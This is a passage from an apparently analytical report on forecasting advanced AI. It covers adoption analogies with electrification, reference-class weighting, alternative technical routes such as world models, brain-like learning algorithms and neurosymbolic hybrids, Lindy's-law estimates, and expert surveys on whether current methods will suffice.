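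Four researchers from the social, cognitive and statistical sciences reached a more definite conclusion in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They argue that people should compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies rather than treat them as intelligent agents in the making. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number that anyone can use. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing, so someone who asks it for a cover letter in effect draws on the letters of thousands of earlier job applicants.

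Farrell and his co-authors infer that such models may make culture more uniform. Developers train a model to be accurate on average, so it does best in common situations and worst in rare ones. They also infer that more data and computing power will not turn these models into agents. In their account, an agent perceives a changing world, revises its beliefs about it and forms new goals.

The inference about agents depends on developers still building models mainly by condensing human writing. Reinforcement learning weakens that assumption, because it can strengthen methods that no person wrote down. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon shows that a forecaster who took "cultural technology" to mean "unable to carry out long projects" would have been wrong, though it doesn't show that the model forms its own goals.

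The point about uniformity is stronger, since it follows from optimising for the average and doesn't depend on whether the model is an agent. In a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of the four add that such models may give no signal when they are dealing with something unfamiliar. They think AI's social consequences are impossible to predict, and propose to map them as they happen. Their work therefore gives forecasters possible mechanisms to watch for, but not when to expect them.

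### Electrification and the adoption of AI

Economic effect is where outside evidence helps most, because economists and historians have watched earlier technologies spread from start to finish. A simple piece of accounting explains why the effect is usually slow at first. A new technology's contribution to an economy's productivity growth is roughly

contribution = share of the economy that uses it × productivity growth in that share

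The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought Britain smaller and later productivity gains than scholars had believed, and almost none before 1830. The industries that used steam were too small for their rapid progress to raise total productivity much. For example, if steam raises productivity by 10% a year in industries that make up 2% of the economy, total productivity grows by only 0.2% a year.

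The way people built factories also delayed the gains from electricity. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it.

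The first factories to switch kept this layout and put one large electric motor where the steam engine had been. That saved very little, according to AcaWiki's *The dynamo and the computer*. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order the work required and run each one only when it was needed. But this meant redesigning the building and retraining the workers.

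The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the 1980s. He argued, in a passage that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, that factories were slow to electrify because replacing a steam or water-powered plant that still worked was unprofitable. An owner had already paid for the old plant, so he compared only its running costs with the full price of a new one. Electrification was therefore delayed until old factories wore out and new ones were built. On David's measures, motors and lighting reached 50% adoption only in the 1920s. In that decade, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of US manufacturing.

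The length of the delay before electrification raised productivity depended on wages, interest rates and the age of existing factories, all of which can differ for AI, so this case does not establish a general rule of 40-year delays. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s surge and point out that electrification went differently in Britain. In the United States, for example, mass immigration had ended by the 1920s, and more expensive labour gave factory owners a stronger reason to reorganise.

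Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of overconfidence in deep learning, applied the history of electrification to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing organisations to make use of those products. The last process is slow, and faster invention does little to speed it up, because it depends on training, regulation, habits and trust. In slides for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

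They supported this with figures from August 2024, when 40% of US adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The underlying study estimated that this raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. These gains are a quarter of the share of hours assisted, so the study in effect assumed that AI made each assisted hour 25% more productive. At that rate, AI would have to assist 20% of all working hours to raise productivity by 5%.

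The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a computer was expensive and its buyers used it for many hours, so AI may have spread more slowly, depending on the measure.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison with personal computers. It argues that AI is more like search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread in years where earlier technologies took decades. A survey of adults also misses companies that build AI directly into their own software, and probably misses the heaviest users. The essay adds that even a slow change can differ in kind from earlier ones.

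The other reply is that AI, unlike the electric motor, may handle its own adoption. A capable AI system could write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would find it fairly easy to bring in an AI that works like a remote employee, because they already know how to bring in remote employees. He therefore expected adoption to be slow and disappointing until such systems arrived, followed by a sudden jump in economic effect.

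### Adoption and output in 2026

By 2026 there was enough data for a partial test. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. If that growth continued in a straight line, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. If it followed an S-curve through the same two figures, they would reach that point in about three and a half years. Either way, AI would reach half of firms within a decade of ChatGPT's release, whereas factory electrification took about four decades to reach 50%. But the thresholds are very different, because a factory that ran half its machinery on electricity had changed a great deal, while a firm can answer yes to the Census question when most of its work is unchanged.

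Large companies are moving faster. The consultancy McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Those flat profits fit the electrification story, in which firms pay for reorganisation long before they benefit. But profit figures alone can't rule out a technology that never delivers much, or one that delivers a lot to every firm at once, so that competition passes the gains on to customers.

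Software developers provide a clearer case, because outsiders can count both what they write and what they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times faster while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

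1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With k at 2.8 and output up by a factor of 1.3, s is about 0.36. On these figures, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, would take as long as before. The 180% is the top of the study's range, so the 36% share is not precise, but the limit applies whenever AI speeds up only part of a job.

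Economists would have expected this, but test scores on coding would not have revealed it. It also shows that the disagreement about the future is over how fast the rest of the work will speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly, because people and institutions do that work, while Aschenbrenner expects AI to take it over too. If AI also made the other 64% twice as fast, releases would rise to more than double their original level.

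So far the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on output and their critics on how quickly people start using AI. Aschenbrenner's prediction is harder to test because he expected weak results until AI could do nearly the whole job. A forecaster could check it by watching whether releases and downloads begin to catch up with coding activity as agents improve.

### Bringing more disciplines into forecasting

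In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues say they think AI forecasting relies on too narrow a set of methods, and they recommend that funders bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers. They also want experts to lay out their disagreements in a structured way, so that officials can see whether two forecasters differ about facts, theories or values. Karger and colleagues did something similar when they separated beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its economic effect.

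Sarma and colleagues recommend involving more disciplines, but they argue only that people from other fields could reveal blind spots. This adds little evidence that mixed panels forecast better. Language models drafted most of the review, so the recommendation is not the joint verdict of economists, historians and cognitive scientists.

Fisher and Severini make a stronger claim for outside expertise and trace the dispute to views of history. In their account, people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress speeds up over the long run. Policymakers who consult only AI experts therefore rely on views of history that those experts may never have examined.

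A forecast can depend heavily on the forecaster's view of history. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but argued that its successors rise even more steeply, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. An economic historian can look at the same two centuries of steam, electricity and computing and expect AI to take decades.

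Including historians therefore won't bring agreement by itself, but on questions narrower than Kurzweil's, evidence can outweigh a person's philosophy of history. For example, someone who believes strongly in acceleration has to explain why downloads did not rise with coding activity, and the large number of firms already using AI needs explaining by anyone who believes in 40-year delays.

### Choosing a fair comparison

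People who forecast from current systems make the serious objection that, with enough fields to choose from, a forecaster can find a comparison to support almost any answer. Someone who wants to predict slow adoption can cite electric motors, and someone who wants to predict fast adoption can cite smartphones. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a reader can't tell how many others the forecaster tried first.

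Steinhardt's answer, in *Anchor Weights for ML*, is to use every comparison available and give more weight to the ones that fit best. He based this on the practice of successful forecasters, who usually average over several reference classes. He also weights broad classes above single examples, because one example may be a fluke. He published his own weights:

| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
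|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations, other biological systems and animals | 0.5 | 5% |

Steinhardt still gives current systems the most weight. He thinks it is indefensible to weight current machine learning five times as heavily as thought experiments, or the reverse, but he accepts that someone could reasonably give thought experiments twice as much weight as current machine learning.

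One reader thought that general weights like these might do harm, because future AI will resemble people in some respects and differ in others, so the right weight depends on the question. Steinhardt agreed, but defended the list as a quick way to reveal hidden disagreements. The reader's point is more useful to forecasters, since the table gives the economy a weight of 4%, which would be far too low in a forecast of wages.

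Fixing the question first also removes much of the freedom to choose comparisons. If the question is when half of American adults will have tried an AI product, smartphones and search engines are good comparisons, because trying a product requires no reorganisation. Electrification and office computing fit better if the question is when AI will raise output per hour across the economy by 10%, because firms have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics were partly arguing about which of these questions mattered.

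A forecaster can also state the assumption behind each comparison, as Steinhardt asks people to do with thought experiments. For example, comparing AI to electrification assumes that people will reorganise firms. Once the forecaster states this, a critic can look for firms where AI does the reorganising and check whether they change faster.

Sarma and colleagues would add outside checks. People independent of the AI companies would challenge the main assumptions of influential models, test how much the results change when those assumptions change, and compare predictions with outcomes. For a forecast of AI adoption, that would mean publishing one date based on electrification and another based on smartphones, with the reasons for preferring either. A forecaster who publishes only the average can still hide a convenient choice of weights, and Steinhardt gives no record of past forecasts that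 would show whether complex systems deserve a weight of 3 or 1.

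## The case for allowing for other routes to advanced AI

The histories of electrification and smartphones help predict how quickly people will take up an AI system that already exists. They are less useful if developers have yet to invent the system that matters, as some prominent researchers think. These researchers accept that language models are useful and still improving, but they deny that the curves METR and others extrapolate lead to advanced AI. They expect developers to get there by another route, meaning a different technical method.

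Yann LeCun would keep deep learning but change what networks learn to predict. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, expects someone to find a learning algorithm like the brain's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Their views imply different dates for advanced AI and very different amounts of warning before it arrives.

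### LeCun on world models

LeCun's main objection to language models is that they cannot predict what an action will do. At Davos in January, he said he could not imagine building agents without this ability, because people plan by predicting the consequences of their actions (Fortune, 2026). He calls the part of a system that makes such predictions a world model, and he thinks it has to learn from video and other sensory data because text leaves out too much.

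The argument borrows from control engineering, where a controller tries out commands on a model of a machine before sending one to the machine itself. It also borrows from child development. In talks, LeCun has compared a language model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the total is

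16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so the raw count exaggerates how much the child learns from them. Children born blind also learn to reason and plan. They still touch and move things, though, so this doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim that intelligence needs contact with the physical world.

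His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by filling gaps. Developers hide part of a video. An encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, and a predictor guesses the list that the encoder would produce for the hidden part. Training then reduces the difference between the guess and the real list. Because the network never has to reproduce pixels, it can ignore the flicker of leaves and keep track of the car behind them. To plan, the system starts from its present state s, predicts the result of each possible action a, and picks the action that brings it closest to a goal g:

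choose a to minimise distance(predictor(s, a), g)

In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company released V-JEPA 2, a system of this type trained on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using it succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. This is planning in LeCun's sense, but only over a few seconds and for a task simple enough for a toddler.

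LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. It has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), where he gave a lecture calling the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". He was equally blunt with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in AMI Labs. LeCun now has a commercial interest in his view being right, as companies that sell language models do in theirs.

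Sarma and colleagues quote LeCun in 2024 as saying that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. Someone can therefore regard language models as a dead end and still expect advanced AI by the mid-2030s. LeCun has also said that advanced AI will arrive gradually, not as a single event. This fits his route, since better world models would first improve robots.

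LeCun's claim about planning looks weakest in software, where language models already complete tasks that take people hours. But a programming agent can try a command, read the error message and undo the damage. His argument is stronger where mistakes are permanent, as when a robot drops a cup.

### Byrnes on the brain's learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) points out that no AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People can do this without a more intelligent being to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. He thinks language models will never be able to, even with better training and tools, because they lack a general ability to work out unfamiliar things for themselves.

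Byrnes draws his evidence from neuroscience. The human cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells, and Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything. The genome, which has to hold the plan for the whole brain, contains less than a gigabyte of information, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming and rockets, neither of which helped their ancestors on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has found it. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the six layers do. Some have been simulated, but Byrnes calls the results toy models with no practical use.

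Byrnes thinks the brain's algorithm differs from a language model's mainly in that it depends much less on imitation. Language models learn most of their skills by predicting what people wrote, which makes them competent quickly but ties them to what people already know. By contrast, deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created one. Byrnes doubts that a network trained on text without grammar would ever do the same.

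Because of this difference, Byrnes expects a sudden rise. He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a great deal of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. He expects that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research and at most about two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario built on language models, researchers and their AI systems put in millions of person-years over the same stretch.

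Byrnes also expects training to need a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, could do that in 23 days at full speed. If he is right, people who watch large data centres will be looking in the wrong place. His estimate depends on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and few other researchers share them.

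One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* accepted that a new method might overtake current ones but expected its abilities to grow more slowly than the piece predicts. The reader argued that somebody will have a version of the algorithm that needs a thousand times as much computing power before anyone has an efficient one, and that AI companies already own the data centres to run it. They could also combine it with language models. Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and the reader estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human play to a level far beyond any human.

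Byrnes anticipates this objection and argues that a slow rise requires some bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but then holds it back for years. He says he can't think of one, but that is weak evidence about a machine nobody has built, because engineers usually discover bottlenecks by running into them. The reader's account also matches how language models developed. Their basic recipe would fit in a short guide, but researchers needed years to make it work well.

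Byrnes expects the new method to arrive in "probably" 5 to 25 years, which from 2025 means 2030 to 2050. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his earlier claim that language models would plateau, and admitted that their progress would probably have surprised him if he had made a guess. He now says they will keep improving, as chess programs do, but will never match people in areas their training data does not cover. This claim is harder to test, because a sceptic can attribute almost any success to something in the data. His example of the billion-dollar company is a better test, because a language model that built one unaided would refute him.

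### Marcus on rules and symbols

Marcus argues that neural networks learn from resemblance to their examples and struggle to apply a rule to inputs unlike those examples. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still produced a 0 at the end. A person would have inferred the rule "repeat what you see", but the network's examples were also consistent with always ending in 0.

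Infants seem to learn such rules early. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of made-up sentences with a repeating pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The babies then paid more attention to sentences that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than to sentences that followed it ("wo fe wo"). All the test syllables were new, so the babies could not have been relying on familiar sounds. Marcus takes such results to mean that the mind manipulates variables, much as algebra uses x to stand for any number, and that AI needs an explicit way to do so.

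In a neural-symbolic hybrid, a neural network suggests ideas and a conventional program applies exact rules. *Alternative AI*, a review by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, cites AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved difficult geometry problems at the level of human experts. AlphaGeometry first uses a rule-based engine to deduce everything it can from a diagram. If the proof is still incomplete, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. Every step of the final proof follows from a stated rule, so a bad suggestion from the language model can't make the proof wrong.

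GESDA's *Alternative AI* also covers two relatives of this approach. Causal AI represents which things affect which others, so a system can predict the result of changing one. Bayesian AI attaches probabilities to beliefs and revises them as evidence arrives, which would let a system keep learning and estimate its own uncertainty. None of these methods has yet matched the success of deep learning. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a separate rule-based engine was no longer necessary for problems of that difficulty.

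It is also unclear how separate Marcus's route is from current deep learning. A language model that writes and runs a short program to check a sum already combines a neural network with symbols, and such tools are part of the current paradigm. If such systems become advanced AI, Marcus could claim that hybrids won, while his opponents could claim that current methods were enough. A forecaster has to decide which route these systems would count towards before assigning a probability to either.

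Sarma and colleagues place Marcus among the more sceptical advocates of a new method, a group whose assumptions they associate with advanced AI arriving in the 2050s or later. His proposal to add rule-based software to neural networks gives little reason to expect a sudden jump, because such software is decades old and developers can add it one piece at a time and see what improves.

### Copying a brain, or building chips like one

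Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for a learning algorithm by copying a particular brain. Researchers would slice preserved tissue very thinly, photograph it with electron microscopes and use software to trace the neurons and their connections. They would then estimate how each cell responds to its inputs and simulate the whole network on a computer.

Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

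The worm and the fly allow a crude extrapolation. The number of neurons mapped in a whole brain or nervous system rose from 302 to 139,000 in 38 years, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take another 19 doublings, or until about 2107. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, and automatic tracing has made recent work much faster. But an emulation also needs to capture how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience, which a wiring map does not show. Researchers used the fly's map to predict which neurons respond when it tastes sugar and begins to feed, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. But by 2025 nobody had reproduced even the worm's full range of behaviour from its wiring. Emulation of a human brain by 2035 therefore looks very unlikely unless AI does most of the research.

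Brain-inspired hardware imitates the way the brain saves energy. An ordinary chip spends much of its energy moving data between processor and memory. A neuromorphic chip keeps memory beside simple electronic neurons, which send a signal only when their input passes a threshold. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion such neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts and uses roughly 10,000 times less power per neuron, although its neurons do far more than Intel's.

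Such chips would mainly make it cheaper to run whatever learning algorithm researchers find. They do not come with an algorithm as good as the brain's. If developers learned to run language models on them, the chips would help the current paradigm instead of replacing it.

### A forecast for 2035

Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 70% chance of being enough for advanced AI. If they are enough, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives by 2035. If they are not, she gives 15%, to cover every other route. The numbers are only an illustration, but together they imply

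(0.70 × 0.80) + (0.30 × 0.15) = 0.56 + 0.045 = 0.605

or 60.5%. If she reports only the case she has studied, she will announce 80%, which is almost 20 points too high on her own beliefs. If she remembers that current methods may fail but treats failure as meaning no advanced AI by 2035, she will announce 56%, which is too low. A narrow forecast can therefore err in either direction.

People who work on language models are more likely to make the first mistake. Byrnes complains that when asked directly, they readily agree that AI methods might change a great deal, but then answer every other question as if they wouldn't. Sceptics are more likely to make the second, and it distorts their forecasts more. A sceptic who gives current methods only a 10% chance, and otherwise agrees with the forecaster, should put the total at 21.5%. If he stops at "language models won't get there", he will say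 8%, which leaves out nearly two-thirds of the total his own views imply.

Other routes also matter more the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. If it hasn't arrived by 2035, the forecaster should lower her confidence that current methods are adequate from 70% to about 35%, because that delay is much more likely if they are inadequate. A forecast for 2045 that considered only current methods would then ignore the roughly 65% chance she gives to their being inadequate.

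Language models might also speed up research on the methods that replace them, in which case the 15% should rise as the models improve. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that systems too limited to become advanced AI are also too limited to invent a method that leads to it. Byrnes expects language models to help about as much as earlier research software did.

### How to put a number on unknown methods

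The 15% is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Nobody can measure progress on a method that does not exist, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs. People who forecast from current systems can fairly object that giving weight to unknown methods will support any date. Sceptics use the possibility of such methods to argue for the second half of the century, Byrnes uses it to argue for some time between 2030 and 2050, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has used it to argue for earlier dates than a rival forecast gave.

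Readers of *Foom and Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong also had trouble estimating when a much better method might arrive. One saw no compelling reason to expect it within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm. Another replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford enough computing power to try. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither gives a numerical estimate.

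*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a way to get one. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within t years is

t / (t + a)

Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, nine years ago. The rule therefore gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Applying it to each of three past advances gives very different inputs to the forecast for 2035:

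| Size of advance needed | Last example | Chance of another by 2035 | Total for 2035 if used in place of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 50% | 71% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 36% | 67% |
| Multi-layer neural network | 1967 | 13% | 60% |

The forecaster's 15% therefore fits the view that advanced AI needs a change about as deep as the invention of multi-layer networks. The essay favours the smaller changes, on the grounds that the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. LeCun would probably agree.

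All three chances are probably too high for this purpose, because finding a new method is only the first step. ChatGPT, for example, came five years after the transformer. The essay argues in response that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computing power is now in place. But more advances may be needed after the next one. Lindy's law also uses no information about AI except a date, so it mainly helps to show that needing a new paradigm does not by itself put advanced AI decades away.

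According to the essay, extrapolating from language models remains the best way to forecast even if they never become advanced AI. On this view, if their progress stalls, companies will try existing alternatives, and whichever works will continue from the same point at the same rate. Byrnes disagrees, and cites a 2020 comparison in which transformers and an older design followed different scaling curves. The comparison shows that a new method can have its own curve, but not whether that curve will be steeper, so it is a better reason for wide uncertainty than for expecting the sudden jump Byrnes predicts.

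Readers can check whether a forecaster is using unknown methods as an excuse by seeing how the forecast changes as time passes. A 15% chance over the nine years to 2035 is about 1.8% a year. If nothing has happened by 2030, about 9% should remain for the last five years. A forecaster who still says 15% in 2030 has nearly doubled the yearly chance and should be able to name the discovery that justified it. The same check applies to a sceptic who always puts advanced AI 30 years away.

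### Signs that another route is gaining ground

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for choosing early warning signs, meant to name such discoveries in advance. They call the signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

The method begins with interviews in which experts discuss only what they know first-hand. An organiser would ask a machine learning researcher where her usual methods fail, and a developmental psychologist which human abilities machines lack. Each gap becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible. A canary is a milestone with many arrows leading out of it, or one that lies on the only path to something important.

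Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. They found three candidates for AI at the level of an average adult. The first is the ability to bind variables, which is close to what Marcus says networks lack. They thought this ability would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. Flexible memory is the second candidate, because it would let a system keep learning as its data changes. The third is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

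The two researchers drew the arrows themselves, so the map is only a demonstration. They would rather have false alarms than miss a real warning. They admit that publishing a list of key obstacles might help developers overcome them sooner, and that AI capabilities might advance so fast after an early warning sign (a "canary") that nobody has time to respond.

Five years later, language models are good at grammar and much mathematics, two of the abilities that the map placed downstream of variable binding. Either ordinary networks learned to bind variables well enough, or some of the arrows were wrong. In both cases, the canary would have shown that AI was advancing, but not that another route was. The same problem affects the list in a forum essay. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and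 reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is hard to believe for reliability, since newer models succeed far more often on METR's tasks of a given length. Current methods could make progress on the others too.

A result is evidence that a different route is gaining ground only if current methods would be unlikely to produce it. The most general evidence would be a new kind of network that, at several sizes and on the same task, improves faster than a transformer as researchers add data or computing power. Researchers can run that comparison cheaply on small models, long before a product exists. For LeCun's route, observers could check whether robots that plan with world models progress from seconds of activity to hours in homes they have never seen. For hybrids, they could remove the rule-based part and measure how much worse the system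 performs. A theory of the cortex that ran as a program and did something commercially useful would support Byrnes's view. A simulated fly that learned new habits as real flies do would be a large step for emulation.

Investment is easier to track but less informative. Some investors take LeCun seriously enough that AMI Labs has raised $1 billion, but the largest technology companies spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues. GESDA expects deep learning's success to keep drawing resources away from the alternatives, so slow progress on other routes may be partly due to how few people are working on them.

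Byrnes expects funding to arrive too late to serve as a warning. He thinks the winning method will look like a niche research topic, with a few good benchmark results and some enthusiasts, until shortly before it overtakes all other methods. Forecasters who take this view seriously should follow small published experiments, especially any in which a system learns a difficult skill from very little data and retains it.

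## Whether current methods will be enough

The forecaster in the worked example gave current methods a 70% chance of being enough for advanced AI. If they are enough, measurements of deep learning systems cover most of what she needs to know about timing. If they aren't, the same measurements mainly help her estimate how soon progress will stall. But her 70% is unclear until she says which methods count as current, and people can disagree about that even when they agree about every experimental result.

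### What counts as a new paradigm

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training larger networks on more text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its competitors soon released similar models. Most people now count both large-scale reinforcement learning and lengthy reasoning as part of the current paradigm, but a forecaster who wrote "current methods" in 2023 would have meant something narrower.

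Who was right about ARC-AGI-1, a well-known test, depends on this difference. The AI researcher François Chollet published the test in 2019 as a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, so four years of larger pre-training runs had raised the score by only 5 percentage points. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough", but argues that o3 was still not AGI.

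Chollet had long said that scaling up language models would not lead to AGI. If o3 belongs to a new paradigm, he was right that something was missing, but developers found it quickly. If o3 is a language model with extra training, he was wrong. More test results can't resolve this disagreement, which is about what to call the method.

Sarma and colleagues' description of the two sides has the same ambiguity. They describe supporters of current methods as allowing for step-by-step reasoning, tools and gradual improvements in design. The doubters they describe include people who expect a new training method to close the gap. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason fits both descriptions, so each side can count it as a success. Companies also publish little about how they train their best models, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when a method has changed.

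When forecasting dates, the size of the missing advance matters more than what it is called. Lindy's law, the rule of thumb from *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gives a 50% chance of another advance as large as the transformer by 2035. If the 2024 change was large enough to count, the last such advance is two years old, and the chance of another within nine years is 9 / (9 + 2), or 82%. Replacing the forecaster's 15% with 82% raises her total for 2035 to 81%, about what it would be if she were certain that current methods were enough.

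This assumes that one more change of that size would be enough. A sceptic who expects a long delay therefore has to argue that the missing piece is much bigger than the one developers found in 2024.

### What researchers believe

In the most quoted survey on this question, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled its community for a 2025 report on the future of the field.

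Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% therefore probably describes a self-selected part of the sample, and few of those people are likely to have worked on the largest models.

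The wording causes a bigger problem. Someone who expected AGI in 2030 after one more advance like o1 could answer "unlikely", because scaling alone would not have been enough, and so could someone who expected AGI in 2090. The answers show that many researchers thought something was missing, but not how much or for how long. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* added to the confusion by describing the question as one about large language models, although it covered every current approach.

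In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The gold-medal olympiad proofs of July 2025, only months later, used no rule-based engine. Mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but symbolic methods should have had their greatest advantage there.

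Surveys like this count opinions without explaining them. Carla Zoe Cremer, who also worked on the canaries, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 to find the reasons behind their views. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. She chose them for the variety of their arguments, so the number on each side doesn't show how common a view was among experts.

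They named 40 limitations of deep learning. Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions, and found five:

- whether networks form abstract concepts
- whether their success on new test data shows real generalisation
- whether they can build causal explanations of their surroundings
- whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
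- whether a system has to act on the world in order to learn about it

Optimists thought that more data and computing power might produce reasoning and planning, and that deep learning may already include the core components of intelligence. One said that existing techniques would certainly work given as much computation as evolution used. Pessimists rarely expected scale to produce new skills. They said current methods lacked grammar, reasoning and abstraction, among other things, and several drew on their knowledge of animal intelligence.

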